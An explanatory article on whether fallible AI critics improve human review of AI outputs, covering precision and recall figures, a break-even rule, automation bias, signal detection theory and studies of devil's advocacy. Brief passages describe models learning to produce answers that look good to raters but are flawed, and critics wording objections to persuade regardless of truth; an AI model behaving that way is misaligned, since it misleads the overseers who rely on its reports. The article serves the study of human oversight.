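# Using unreliable AI critics to improve human oversight decisions

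## What is an AI critic, and why consult one that makes mistakes?

An AI critic is a model that points out possible faults in another AI's work to help a person decide whether to accept it. The idea comes from research on human oversight of AI, where researchers worry that models now produce more work, and harder work, than people can check unaided. Software companies already use critics on a large scale. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's code critic handled more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside the company as of October 2025.

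AI critics sometimes object to work that is fine and miss real faults. A person who consults one may therefore make better or worse decisions than they would have made alone, and it is not obvious in advance which.

The arrangement has three parties. One model produces the output under review, which may be an answer, code, a report or an action that an AI agent proposes to take. The critic, also a model, reads that output and names faults it may contain. Only the reviewer, who is always a person, can then accept, reject or rate the output. The same model can fill both machine roles. Trębacz and colleagues point out that OpenAI's code writer and code critic are the same underlying model with different tasks. The critic may well share some of the writer's blind spots as a result.

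### A short program and two objections

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), which announced a critic called CriticGPT, gives a small example. A model is asked to write a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside a folder called `/safedir`. The model's program converts the requested path to its full form and opens the file only if that full path starts with the characters "/safedir".

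Suppose a critic now returns two objections. The first is that the test on the opening characters is too loose. This is true, and CriticGPT raised it. A file in a folder called `/safedir-old` also has a path that starts with "/safedir", so the program would hand it over. The second is that an attacker could climb out of the folder by asking for `/safedir/../etc/passwd`, where "../" means going up one level. This objection is false here, although it describes a classic attack and sounds at least as alarming as the first. The program gets the full path from a function called `abspath`, which returns a normalised path according to the documentation of Python's *os.path* module. Normalising works out the "../" steps before the test, so the program tests `/etc/passwd` and refuses the request.

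The right decision is to reject the program, but the reviewer's reason matters too. A reviewer who believes only the false objection will ask for a filter against "../" and get back a program with a useless filter and the same flaw. Another might check the "../" claim first, find it false, conclude that the whole critique is nonsense, and accept the program.

Each possible fault has four outcomes, since it is either real or not and the critic either names it or does not.

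| | The critic names it | The critic does not name it |
|---|---|---|
| The fault is real | True objection: folders with similar names get through | Miss: a link inside `/safedir` can lead to a file elsewhere |
| The fault is not real | False objection: "../" escapes the folder | Justified silence: the program converts relative paths correctly |

The miss in the table is a real weakness in the program. `abspath` does not follow links, so a link inside the folder passes the test wherever it leads. CriticGPT did mention links, but the imagined critic does not. The reviewer's job is hard because the reviewer can tell which column of the table applies but not which row. Objections aren't labeled true or false, and silence looks the same whether or not the critic has missed something.

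The same two errors occur outside programming. *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026), a paper on scientific peer review, describes two hypothetical reviews. One overlooks a missing baseline comparison, and the other alleges a leak of test data although the submission documents a clean split. The first review needs to add a concern, while the second needs to drop one. The paper argues that as critics produce more objections, the hard part shifts from thinking of objections to working out which ones hold up against the evidence.

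### Why reviewers need help

Some AI outputs are too long for people to check in a reasonable time. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that drafts legal contracts several thousand pages long. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify one such contract, but if a second AI points to a flaw in a few lines, they can judge that criticism quickly. Records of AI agents' work are also becoming very long. In *Transect*, from the UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) examined a single run in which an agent had to produce a machine-learning paper. The run generated 13 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), 89% of them from helper agents to which the main agent had delegated work. They note that reviewers' time cannot grow in proportion to the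 length of these records.

Mistaken judgments of AI outputs matter beyond the one contract or program being checked, because developers use people's judgments to train models, evaluate them and monitor them in use (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025, *Human-AI Complementarity*). Errors compound in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate outputs and the developer trains the model to produce what people rate highly, so if raters cannot see a fault, the training rewards it. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) warned that a model might in this way learn to give answers that look good to the evaluator but are systematically flawed.

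That paper also introduced critics trained to help human evaluators. OpenAI researchers fine-tuned language models to criticize short summaries, then showed up to eight criticisms at a time to people looking for flaws in the summaries. With this help, people found about 50% more flaws. When the writer of a summary had planted a flaw, they found it 45% of the time instead of 27%.

People consult fallible critics in the hope that confirming a fault is easier than finding it. This is true of the program, where thinking of a folder called `/safedir-old` takes some imagination, but confirming that it gets through takes one test run. But the advantage can shrink or vanish. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) argues that exposing a flaw is useful only if the person judging recognises it as one. Pilditch and colleagues add that a model that helps analyse a long record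 produces more text to interpret, can overstate its confidence, and makes errors that are hard to verify.

### Why erring is the normal case

No AI critic is free of mistakes, and measurements from 2026 give an idea of how far away such a critic is.

For *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), Yang, He and colleagues collected 1,000 bugs that people had confirmed and fixed in public software projects, and gave AI critics the code changes that had introduced them. The best critic, which ran on Claude Opus 5, named the bug among its top five comments in 71.9% of cases, up from a best of 47.7% five months earlier. Later models may well do better, but this critic still missed more than a quarter of the bugs. Results were worse on large changes and on bugs that could not be identified from the changed lines alone, and they fell by up to 25.5% on a company's private code.

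The same study reports a bug detection rate of 50% for human reviewers and 82.1% for people and AI together, but no person in the study read the AI's comments and decided anything. The human score is 50% because of how the bugs were chosen. Half came from comments that human reviewers had made before the change went in, and the other half had slipped past them. The AI named 64.2% of the bugs that the reviewers missed, and the combined figure adds these to the half they caught (50% + 0.642 × 50% = 82.1%). Reviewers could reach that figure if they recognised every correct objection the AI raised, but the study didn't test whether they can.

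Other critics do much worse. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested nine systems on a similar benchmark, and the strongest found about a third of the known defects. Older models and simpler set-ups probably account for most of the gap. One commercial tool, Gemini Code Assist, made comments that were useful 78.0% of the time but found only 8.1% of the known defects. Such a critic may have respectable precision (the share of its objections that are real) but very poor recall (the share of real defects that it names). To some degree, developers can choose whether a critic misses more defects or raises more false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues deliberately gave up some recall to spare programmers false alarms.

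The same is true outside code. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Between 82% and 86% of the AI critics' points were correct, depending on the model. Human referees made mistakes too, with 92% of points correct for the best-rated referee of each paper and 79% for the lowest-rated. About a quarter of the AI criticisms raised something that no human referee had mentioned, and about 82% of those were correct. Correct criticisms that humans missed are the main reason to put up with the wrong ones. The figures are slightly uncertain, since two scientists who judged the same criticism agreed 86% of the time on whether it was correct.

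The realistic comparison is between a reviewer with a fallible critic and the same reviewer without it. Saunders and colleagues wrote that a critic's objections don't all need to be valid to help, although too many invalid ones would waste people's time.

### Assistants, consultants and debates

Much of the experimental evidence on whether AI help improves people's judgment comes from systems that are similar to critics in the strict sense, and the differences affect which findings apply to critics.

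The most familiar kind of AI assistant gives the reviewer an answer. Jain and colleagues built one for checking facts in AI-written sentences. Some versions showed the assistant's own verdict, accurate or inaccurate, with a confidence score and its reasoning, while others showed only search results and quotations. A reviewer can follow a verdict without reading anything else. A critic gives reasons for doubt and in principle leaves the verdict to the reviewer, though a hurried reviewer may treat an objection alone as a verdict.

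In a consultancy, one AI argues for an answer, rather than attacking one as a critic does, and a person, who can usually question it, decides whether to believe it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that anyone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in a similar position. In experiments, however, the consultant is often made to argue for the wrong answer half the time, as in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), so a person who always agrees with it is right 50% of the time. Someone who always agreed with a critic whose objections are right five times in six would be wrong far less often. Such experiments are therefore better evidence of whether people can spot a bad argument than of how much harm a typical critic does. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) also tested a milder version,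 open consultancy, in which the AI chooses which answer to defend.

In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers before a human judge. Shah and colleagues present debate as the next step after critique, for cases where the reviewer cannot tell whether a critique is accurate and needs a second AI to attack it. When a question has two possible answers, the judge knows that one side is right, but a critic's objections may all be true or all be false. In devil's advocacy, a similar human practice, someone is assigned to attack a plan without proposing another. Researchers tested it long before AI critics existed.

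### How a mistaken critic makes decisions worse

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) defines automation bias as people's tendency to assume that a machine's solutions are correct and to pay too little attention to information that contradicts them. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes a more formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. In an omission error, a person fails to notice a problem because the machine did not flag it. In a commission error, a person wrongly follows what the machine did flag. Omission errors correspond to a critic's misses, and commission errors to its false objections.

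Software alerts, which are about the simplest critics, can reduce or increase human error. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which people prescribed medicines with software that warned of possible errors. Compared with no software, correct software cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect software raised them by 86.6%. People acted on false alerts, and they overlooked more errors when the software gave no alert than when they had no software.

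Confirmation bias is the broader tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes and discount the rest. It can lead reviewers to trust the critic too little. Recchia and colleagues suggest that a person who evaluates an AI may start out convinced that it is highly competent, since otherwise nobody would pay for the evaluation. Such a reviewer may dismiss the critic's valid objection to the program because the program looks professional. A warning such as "be sceptical of the critic" therefore reduces the risk of trusting the critic too much but increases the risk of trusting it too little.

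A critic's mistakes can lead to a worse decision in three main ways. The first is anchoring, in which a reviewer's judgment stays too close to the first view they were shown. A reviewer who reads the "../" objection before the code may spend the whole review on ways to climb out of a folder and never think about folder names. Even experts can be strongly affected. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms next to what they believed were an AI's suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings among the most experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The review classes this as automation bias, and the radiologists saw a complete rating, so an objection alone may have a weaker effect.

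A critic can overload a reviewer by raising too many objections. If the objection about `/safedir-old` comes fourteenth in a list of twenty, after complaints about comments and variable names, the reviewer may never get to it, or may be too tired to test it. Engineers who use code critics told Pereira and colleagues that noisy comments slow their work and put teams off adopting the tools. Teams that don't adopt a tool for this reason also miss its correct objections.

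False reassurance is unjustified confidence in an output because a critic approved it or raised no objection. Suppose the reviewer has the loose test repaired and runs the critic again. The critic finds nothing and the program goes into use, but links still lead out of the folder. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk because teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee. A clean review means little when the critic's recall is low, since a tool that finds 8.1% of known defects misses about 92% of them.

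## How accurate must a critic be to be worth consulting?

The accuracy a critic needs depends on how common faults are, how much harm each kind of mistake does, how long an objection takes to check, and how much the critic's errors overlap with the reviewer's. A critic can save a reviewer a lot of work even if most of its objections are false. In other cases, a critic that judges 80% of outputs correctly can lead to worse decisions than no critic at all.

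### What an objection tells the reviewer

Suppose a reviewer must decide on 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are flawed. The critic objects to 80 of the flawed outputs and 180 of the 900 sound ones. For simplicity, each output gets at most one objection, and an objection to a flawed output identifies the real fault. Of the 260 objections, 80 (31%) are correct. The critic doesn't object to the other 740 outputs, of which 20 (2.7%) are flawed.

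This critic gives the right signal on 800 of the 1,000 outputs, yet more than two thirds of its objections are false. Sound outputs outnumber flawed ones nine to one, so even if the critic objects to only a modest share of the sound ones, its false objections can outnumber its correct ones.

Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of something after new evidence, produces the same result in terms of odds. Before the critic responds, the odds of a fault are 1:9. The critic objects to 80% of flawed outputs and 20% of sound ones, so an objection multiplies the odds by four, to 4:9, and silence divides them by four, to 1:36. If 10 of the 1,000 outputs were flawed instead of 100, the same critic's objections would be right only 4% of the time.

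How the reviewer should handle the 260 objections depends on how much harm each mistake does and how long each check takes. In the table, a check takes ten minutes.

| What the reviewer does | Flawed outputs accepted | Sound outputs rejected | Wrong decisions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the critic and accepts everything | 100 | 0 | 100 | none |
| Obeys every objection | 20 | 180 | 200 | none |
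| Checks every objection, never mistaken | 20 | 0 | 20 | 43 hours |
| Checks every objection, right nine times in ten | 28 | 18 | 46 | 43 hours |
| Checks all 1,000 outputs without the critic, never mistaken | 0 | 0 | 0 | 167 hours |

Obeying the critic doubles the number of wrong decisions, but it can still be the better policy. It stops 80 flawed outputs and causes 180 needless rejections, which is worthwhile if accepting a flawed output does more than 2.25 times as much harm as rejecting a sound one. That might be the case if the flaw is a security hole and a rejection only causes a delay.

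Checking the objections takes about 33 minutes for each fault found (ten minutes divided by the 31% precision). A reviewer who picked outputs at random would need 100 minutes per fault. So the critic triples the number of faults a reviewer finds per hour, even though most of its objections are false.

Current critics can do much better than this on easy material. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026), six models reviewed short Python and Java programs, explained any rejection and proposed a fix. They accepted 0.8% of the buggy programs and rejected 5.9% of the correct ones. At those rates, if 10 programs in 100 are buggy, about 65% of rejections are right. If one in 100 is buggy, only about 15% are right, because there are fewer bugs to find and the critics' error rates stay the same. Bugs in real code changes are also harder to spot than these planted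 ones. The best critic that Yang and colleagues tested missed more than a quarter of the real bugs.

### The break-even rule

Most reviewers rely partly on a critic, which helps them when the critic is right and hurts them when it is wrong.

Say that AI help adds g percentage points to the reviewer's accuracy on cases where the AI is right, and takes away l points on cases where it is wrong. If the AI is right in a share p of all cases, the average change is

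p × g − (1 − p) × l.

Consulting an AI critic benefits the reviewer on average only if p, the probability that the critic is right, is greater than l / (g + l), where g is the reviewer's gain when the critic is right and l is the loss when it is wrong. With g = 10 and l = 20, the critic must be right more than two thirds of the time. If it is right in 90% of cases, the reviewer gains 7 points on average, and if it is right in 60%, the reviewer loses 2.

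The rule so far ignores the time it takes to read the critique. Suppose the reviewer could have gained c points of accuracy by using that time to study the output. Then p must be greater than (l + c) / (g + l). In the example, a c of 1 point raises the threshold from 67% to 70%, and a c of 5 raises it to 83%. Once c reaches g, even a critic that never errs is no better than studying the output.

The critic's accuracy here counts its silences as well as its objections, so a critic can help on average even if one of the two does harm. The critic in the example is right on 80% of outputs, so with g = 10 and l = 20 it adds 4 points on average. Suppose g and l are the same after an objection as after silence. The reviewer then loses about 11 points on the outputs the critic objects to, because only 31% of the objections are right, but gains enough on the other outputs to make up for it. Such a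 reviewer would do better to treat the critic's silence as mild reassurance and ignore its objections, unless there is time to check them. In practice, g and l probably differ between objections and silences, so anyone who measures them should do so separately for each.

Measured break-even points vary a good deal. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions on matters such as skin cancer, deepfakes and fake hotel reviews. Its estimates imply that AI advice added about 5.5 points when the AI was right and subtracted about 5.3 when it was wrong, which puts the break-even point at about 49%. The AI was right 77% of the time, so the advice helped overall. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), one method of help had a break-even point of 69%, but the AI was right only 65% of the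 time, so the help did more harm than good.

These assistants gave answers. A critic that only raises doubts may have a smaller g and a smaller l, and the rule depends on their ratio.

### Accuracy where the AI is wrong

To find g and l, an experimenter has to measure the reviewer's accuracy separately on cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong. Shi and colleagues call these accuracies q₁ and q₀, respectively. The rise in q₁ that comes with help is g, and the fall in q₀ is l.

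They also define two shares of all cases. The opportunity is the share where the person is right and the AI is wrong, so the person could correct the AI. The risk is the share where the person is wrong and the AI is right, so the person could overrule a correct answer. When the AI is a critic, its answer is the verdict that its objection or silence implies.

Here is an invented example with an AI that is right 80% of the time, again with g = 10 and l = 20.

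| | Reviewer alone | Reviewer with AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI is right (q₁) | 75% | 85% |
| Accuracy when the AI is wrong (q₀) | 60% | 40% |
| Overall accuracy | 72% | 76% |
| Opportunity | 12% | 8% |
| Risk | 20% | 12% |

Help raises overall accuracy by 4 points, but the AI alone would have scored 80%. The reason to have a human reviewer is to catch the AI's errors, and with help the reviewer catches only 8 of these in every 100 cases, down from 12. An experimenter who measured only overall accuracy would miss this drop and call the help a success.

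The loss matters most when someone else combines the two judgments later. A referee who always knew whether to go with the person or the AI would be right in 92% of cases with the unaided reviewer (80% plus the opportunity of 12%), but in only 88% with the aided one. In general, such a referee can improve on the better of the two sources by at most the smaller of the opportunity and the risk. These figures are upper limits, because no real referee always knows which source to go with.

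Whether the trade is acceptable depends on the purpose. A firm that wants as many correct decisions as possible is better off with 76% than 72%. A developer who relies on reviewers to catch a model's mistakes and then trains the model on their judgments has more reason to worry about q₀.

### Why free advice can still hurt

In theory, consulting a critic should not make a reviewer's decisions worse. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a rational person always does at least as well, on average, by making a free observation before deciding. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

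In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow illustrate the proof with a racing tip. Someone considering a bet on a horse can first listen to a tipster, who may be unreliable. Whatever the tip, the bettor then chooses the option that looks best. They can always do what they would have done without the tip, so listening cannot lower what they expect to win.

The same holds for the 1,000 outputs. A reviewer who has no time for checks and minds both kinds of mistake equally will accept an output even after the critic objects, because the chance of a fault is still only 31%, so the critic makes no difference. If accepting a flawed output is five times as bad as rejecting a sound one, rejection is right whenever the chance of a fault exceeds one in six. The reviewer then rejects after an objection, accepts after silence, and does much better than without the critic.

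The guarantee holds only on average, since a particular tip may mislead. Ahmed and Salow dispute it even for ideal reasoners in some unusual cases, such as when a glance at an unmarked clock leaves the observer unsure what they saw. Real reviewers face a more ordinary problem, which is that they may use the help badly. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for common measures of error, the effect of AI help equals the value of its information to an ideal user minus a penalty for this misuse, so help does harm when the penalty exceeds that value.

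Reviewers can misuse a critic's advice by giving it too much or too little weight. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people tell a signal from noise, can be used to work out the right weight. In this theory, each output looks more or less suspicious to the reviewer, who rejects any that exceed a certain cutoff. Flawed outputs look more suspicious on average than sound ones, but the two groups overlap. The reviewer's sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The reviewer should lower the cutoff when the critic objects, so that less suspicion of their own is enough to reject the output, and raise it when the critic is silent. The better the critic, the wider the gap between these two cutoffs should be.

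Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated the most that a yes-or-no aid can add. A person with a sensitivity (d′) of 1 is right about 69% of the time if half of all outputs are flawed. An equally sensitive aid, whose errors are unrelated to the person's, can raise the combined d′ to about 1.3, or 74% accuracy. With an aid half as sensitive, the best possible d′ is 1.08, or between 70% and 71% accuracy, so a reviewer who ignores the aid loses only a point or so. A reviewer who simply obeys it drops to its accuracy of about 60%, nine points below what they would achieve alone.

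In the experiments that Meyer and Kuchar review, people mostly shifted their cutoffs too little. But in one experiment, a highly reliable visual cue led people to neglect a sound they had to detect, even though they could have detected the sound more reliably than the cue indicated it. More recent evidence also suggests that people generally give aids too little weight. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's help. They gave the AI's information about a quarter of the ideal weight, and their accuracy still rose by 21 points. However, the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment gave the AI too much weight, so it isn't safe to assume that people will underuse a critic.

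Good's theorem also assumes that attention is "free", meaning that using it takes no money or time and displaces no other opportunities. But reading 260 objections takes time that a reviewer could spend on other work. Frequent false alarms may also wear down the reviewer's willingness to respond at all.

A reviewer may not know how reliable a critic is, or may be wrong about it. Someone who hears that the critic is "80% accurate" could easily take an objection to be 80% likely to be true, when the correct figure is 31%. Even a critic that is usually wrong would be useful to someone who knew this, since they could do the opposite of what it suggested. A critic could help by reporting its confidence in each case. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) derives the best policy for a person who gets a prediction with a confidence score: follow the AI only when its confidence is above the level at which it becomes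 more accurate than the person. An AI whose confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones more sharply can therefore be more useful. If an AI's confidence is always high, the person can't use it to decide when to follow the AI.

The theorem also assumes that the person knows how the advice was produced. A critic may word its objections to persuade, and one trained on people's approval may learn to make every objection sound convincing, whether or not it is true. Unlike an ideal reasoner, a reviewer who takes objections at face value would not allow for this. Ahmed and Salow cite work by Geanakoplos in which taking information at face value makes it harmful.

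### Objections that a reviewer can check

A reviewer who can test an objection doesn't have to trust the critic. If the test is reliable, a false objection no longer changes the decision, so l falls towards zero, and the break-even point falls with it. The reviewer still has to spend time testing. If objections take one minute each to test and only 5% are right, the reviewer spends an average of 20 minutes for each fault found. A vague complaint that the code "may be fragile" could take an hour to investigate, so even if half of such complaints were right, each fault would take an average of two hours to find.

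Farrag gives a good example of a checkable objection. A small model, Claude Haiku, rejected a function meant to compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Its objection was that with inputs of 35 and 21, the function calls itself with 14 and 21, then repeats that call forever. Its response also identified the faulty line and included a repair that returned the correct answer, 7. A programmer can confirm all this in under a minute without judging Haiku's reliability.

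A failing input from a critic is better evidence of a bug than a proposed fix. When the models rejected programs in which Farrag found no fault, 71% of their fixes also passed the tests, because a rewritten version of a correct program is often still correct. A passing fix therefore doesn't show that the original program was broken. The other 29% failed the tests or did not run, so a programmer who applied such fixes untested would sometimes break working code.

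Checking critics' objections can even reveal errors in the answer key. Farrag first removed programs whose labels disagreed with stronger tests, and the critics still seemed to reject 16.0% of the remaining correct programs. Farrag then ran counterexamples, some from the critics' own reviews, and found at least 77 defective programs among the 135 "correct" ones that a critic had rejected. The false rejection rate fell to 5.9%, or to 8.7% if programs that fail only at the limits of a number type still count as correct. Farrag looked hardest for defects where the critics had objected, which may make them look somewhat more accurate than they are, but many of their objections had seemed false only because nobody had tested them.

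An older vision experiment had a similar result. People had to spot a slightly longer line among 16 lines in four groups, and some of them got a cue. Meyer and Kuchar report that the cue helped only when it showed which group to look at. People also reacted to a cue that showed only that there was a longer line somewhere, but it did not help them.

A line number or a failing test helps only with the faults that the critic names, so the reviewer has nothing to check when the critic reports no fault. Some objections, such as a complaint that a summary gives a misleading impression, have no quick test either, and the reviewer still has to judge how far to trust the critic.

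### Errors that the reviewer does not share

Suppose a reviewer working alone would find 60 of 100 flawed outputs. A critic that finds the same 60 adds nothing, except perhaps confidence. A critic that finds 60 independently of the reviewer would catch 24 of the 40 the reviewer missed, bringing the total to 84. A critic that finds only 20, all among those 40, would bring the total to 80. The weaker critic is much more useful than the one that finds the same 60 as the reviewer, but a test of each critic alone would show only that it finds fewer flawed outputs.

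How much a critic's agreement should raise a person's confidence also depends on whether their errors are independent. Amin and colleagues describe a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and each raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient, the chance of disease is 6.5%. If both do and their errors are independent, it rises to 83%. But if the AI reads the X-ray the same way as the doctor and always flags the same patients, its agreement adds no information and the chance stays at 6.5%. A doctor who takes that agreement as independent confirmation will treat many healthy people.

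Economists call the mistake of counting the same evidence twice correlation neglect. Kong and colleagues show that because of this mistake, a more capable AI can make a person less accurate. When the AI's evidence largely repeats what the person already knows, a stronger AI supplies more evidence to count twice. In their model, though, double-counting alone does little damage. A person who is right 76% of the time unaided, and who takes the AI's evidence at full value, loses little more than one percentage point of accuracy in the worst case. The larger losses in experiments probably have other causes, such as excessive trust or failure to look at the AI's output.

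In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) had 145 people and five image-recognition programs sort blurred pictures into 16 categories, and used a statistical model to combine the answers in pairs. The correlation between the judgments of a person and a program was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 between two people or two programs. Because of this greater independence, adding a program to a person could help more than adding a second person, even when the program was less accurate. The gap in accuracy had to be fairly small, however, and the weakest program did not always help. They concluded that good AI advice should be accurate and as independent as possible of human judgment.

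That experiment used older image classifiers, but Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern with recent language models. A more serious limitation is that an algorithm combined the answers, using weights learned from data. The result shows how much useful information a person and a machine have between them, but a reviewer who reads a critique has to do the weighing unaided. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) offers a partial remedy in theory. If the AI tends to be right where the person is wrong, the person can use strategies that guarantee an improvement even without knowing exactly how good each source is.

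Showing people the AI's view before they decide can remove the independence that made that view valuable. Berger and colleagues compared ordinary AI advice with a procedure in which a person and the AI judge separately, and a second person, who sees no AI advice, settles any disagreement. The procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, but it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases. When ordinary advice contradicted people's own view, they adopted it only 34% of the time if it was right and 20% if it was wrong. The second person sided with the AI much more often, whether it was right or wrong. Compared with ordinary advice, the procedure therefore gained 10.4 points when the AI was right and lost 11.9 when it was wrong, so the AI had to be right more than about 53% of the time for the procedure to do better.

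## Did devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry improve human decisions?

Management researchers have studied organised criticism of business plans since the late 1960s, and in most of their experiments it improved decisions. Groups that argued by a set procedure usually wrote better plans than groups that talked until they agreed. People who read a critique next to an expert's plan mostly did better than people who read the plan alone. Researchers never settled which form of criticism works best, partly because they used the same names for different procedures.

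### Four ways to decide about a factory

Suppose a bicycle company's planners want to build a second factory. Sales rose 20% last year, and the current factory can't keep up. The plan assumes demand will stay high.

In the expert approach, the company's executives read the staff's proposal and decide. The staff are the experts, and nobody has the job of opposing them.

Devil's advocacy assigns someone to criticize a plan. *Conflict Management in Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus-Based Decision Making Approaches* (Tung and Quaddus, 2001) describes a typical version for groups. Some members write the plan and state its assumptions, then the others, who had no part in writing it, look for faults. They might object that sales rose only because a flood closed a rival's factory, or that the company could not repay its loan if interest rates went up. The planners revise the plan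 where they think the critics are right, and the exchange continues until both sides accept the result. The critics never have to propose an alternative. They may also be less persuasive than people who sincerely disagree, because they criticize the plan as part of their job.

Dialectical inquiry adds a competing plan. Half of the group argues for the factory and lists the assumptions behind it. The other half starts from opposite assumptions, for example that demand will fall as soon as the rival reopens, and develops a plan from the same sales figures. It might propose hiring a subcontractor for a year and opening repair shops. The two halves debate, and then the whole group agrees on which assumptions to accept and on a plan that fits them. This can be a third plan, such as leasing a small workshop, whereas the judge of an AI debate has to pick one of two answers.

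In a consensus discussion, the group works together, often with a facilitator, to find a solution everyone supports. No one is required to mention the flood, though someone may well do so.

An AI critic that lists faults in an output is a kind of devil's advocate. A critic that also writes its own version of the output is closer to dialectical inquiry, especially if it starts from a different reading of the task.

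### A company with two camps

In *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning*, Mason (1969) argued that a good planning technique should expose a plan's assumptions so that managers can reconsider them, and should suggest new and more relevant ones. Existing techniques often failed to meet these requirements, so Mason proposed dialectical inquiry. A devil's advocate can point out that the factory plan depends on lasting demand, but doesn't have to suggest a better forecast.

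Simko (1992) recounts in *An Empirical Investigation of Dialectical Inquiry in Group Problem-Solving Technologies* how Mason tried the method in a company whose top executives had split into two camps with nearly opposite views of how to run it. A deadline left no time to test who was right, so Mason presented both sides in a structured debate. He went through the company's operating data, such as its profits and return on investment, and showed that every figure could support either plan. The executives disagreed about their assumptions, not about the facts as they had thought. After the debate, they wrote a new plan.

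The case illustrates the method well but is weak evidence that it works. Mason had no second company to compare with, and the executives were already at odds, so nobody had to create an opposition. Mason and the management scholar Ian Mitroff later used similar methods elsewhere. Chanin, Wulwick and Shapiro (1984) wrote in *A Study of Comparative Effectiveness of Problem-Solving Technologies* that those studies had no control groups and measured success by the opinions of the participants or the researchers. Cosier, Ruble and Aplin (1978) had also objected earlier, in *An Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Dialectical Inquiry Systems*, that managers had reacted well to dialectical inquiry but nobody had shown that it led to better plans or performance.

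Mitroff replied in 1982 that dialectical inquiry is meant to help people discover new options, not to choose the best from a fixed list. His objection is fair for experiments in which participants only have to find a right answer, since such tasks leave little room for new ideas. But good new options should eventually improve a company's results, which experiments can measure.

### Criticism on paper

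Simko describes two laboratory experiments by Richard Cosier and colleagues. In one, 84 MBA students made predictions using advice that either mostly agreed or conflicted. The students found the conflicting advice more helpful, but their predictions were not significantly more accurate with it. So when people like a critic, that is weak evidence that it improves their decisions.

In the other experiment, 108 business undergraduates played the manager of a small retailer that sold two products. Over eight rounds, they set prices, product mix, advertising and promotions. Without knowing it, they were working in three different markets. After the second round, some students received an expert's plan, some a plan with a critique, and some a plan with a counterplan, while a control group got no help. In all three markets, students who received the critique earned more than those who received the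 plan alone or with a counterplan. They earned more than the control group in only two of the three.

*Effects of the expert, devil's advocate, and dialectical inquiry methods* (Schwenk and Cosier, 1980) used a task in which participants had to learn how to weigh several clues. By Simko's account, 96 business undergraduates predicted companies' price/earnings ratios (the share price divided by the earnings per share). The clues were how easily the company could pay its short-term bills, how fast it sold its inventory, and how much debt it had compared with its equity. In tasks of this kind, the experimenter sets how strongly each clue is related to the answer and how much depends on chance. The experimenter can therefore measure how far off a prediction was, which isn't possible for a plan to build a hypothetical factory.

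The students got their advice as a plan, a plan and a critique, or a plan and a counterplan. Schwenk and Cosier concluded that the critique encourages people to examine the expert's assumptions, and perhaps to form their own from the data, while the counterplan encourages them to choose between two sets of assumptions. Suppose the expert's plan is based on the assumption that fast-selling stock raises the ratio, and the counterplan on the assumption that it lowers the ratio, when only debt matters. Anyone who chooses between the two will be wrong, but someone who reads in a critique that the expert's evidence on stock is weak has a reason to go back to the figures and may notice the debt.

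Chanin and Shapiro (1982) reported in *Comparison of Problem-Solving Technologies* that dialectical inquiry had done worse than devil's advocacy and the expert approach in this line of experiments, or at best equally well. The experiments included one that Cosier published in 1978. Chanin and Shapiro preferred dialectical methods and thought the experiments were unfair to those methods, so their summary probably doesn't understate how well dialectical inquiry did.

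Whether a critique helps in such a task depends on how often the expert is right, by the same reasoning as in the break-even rule. Almost any critic would look useful in an experiment that mostly used bad plans, and critics would look harmful if most of the plans were good.

Schwenk (1984), in *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, found direct evidence that criticism makes people rely less on an expert. Participants read about a company and wrote alternative strategies and recommendations for it. Devil's advocacy reduced the influence of an expert report on their final recommendations, but dialectical inquiry did not. Relying less on an AI output helps a reviewer when the output is bad but hurts when it is good. Dialectical inquiry may have failed to reduce the report's influence because, although a counterplan gives people an alternative,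 they have little reason to reject the expert's plan if neither plan is criticized.

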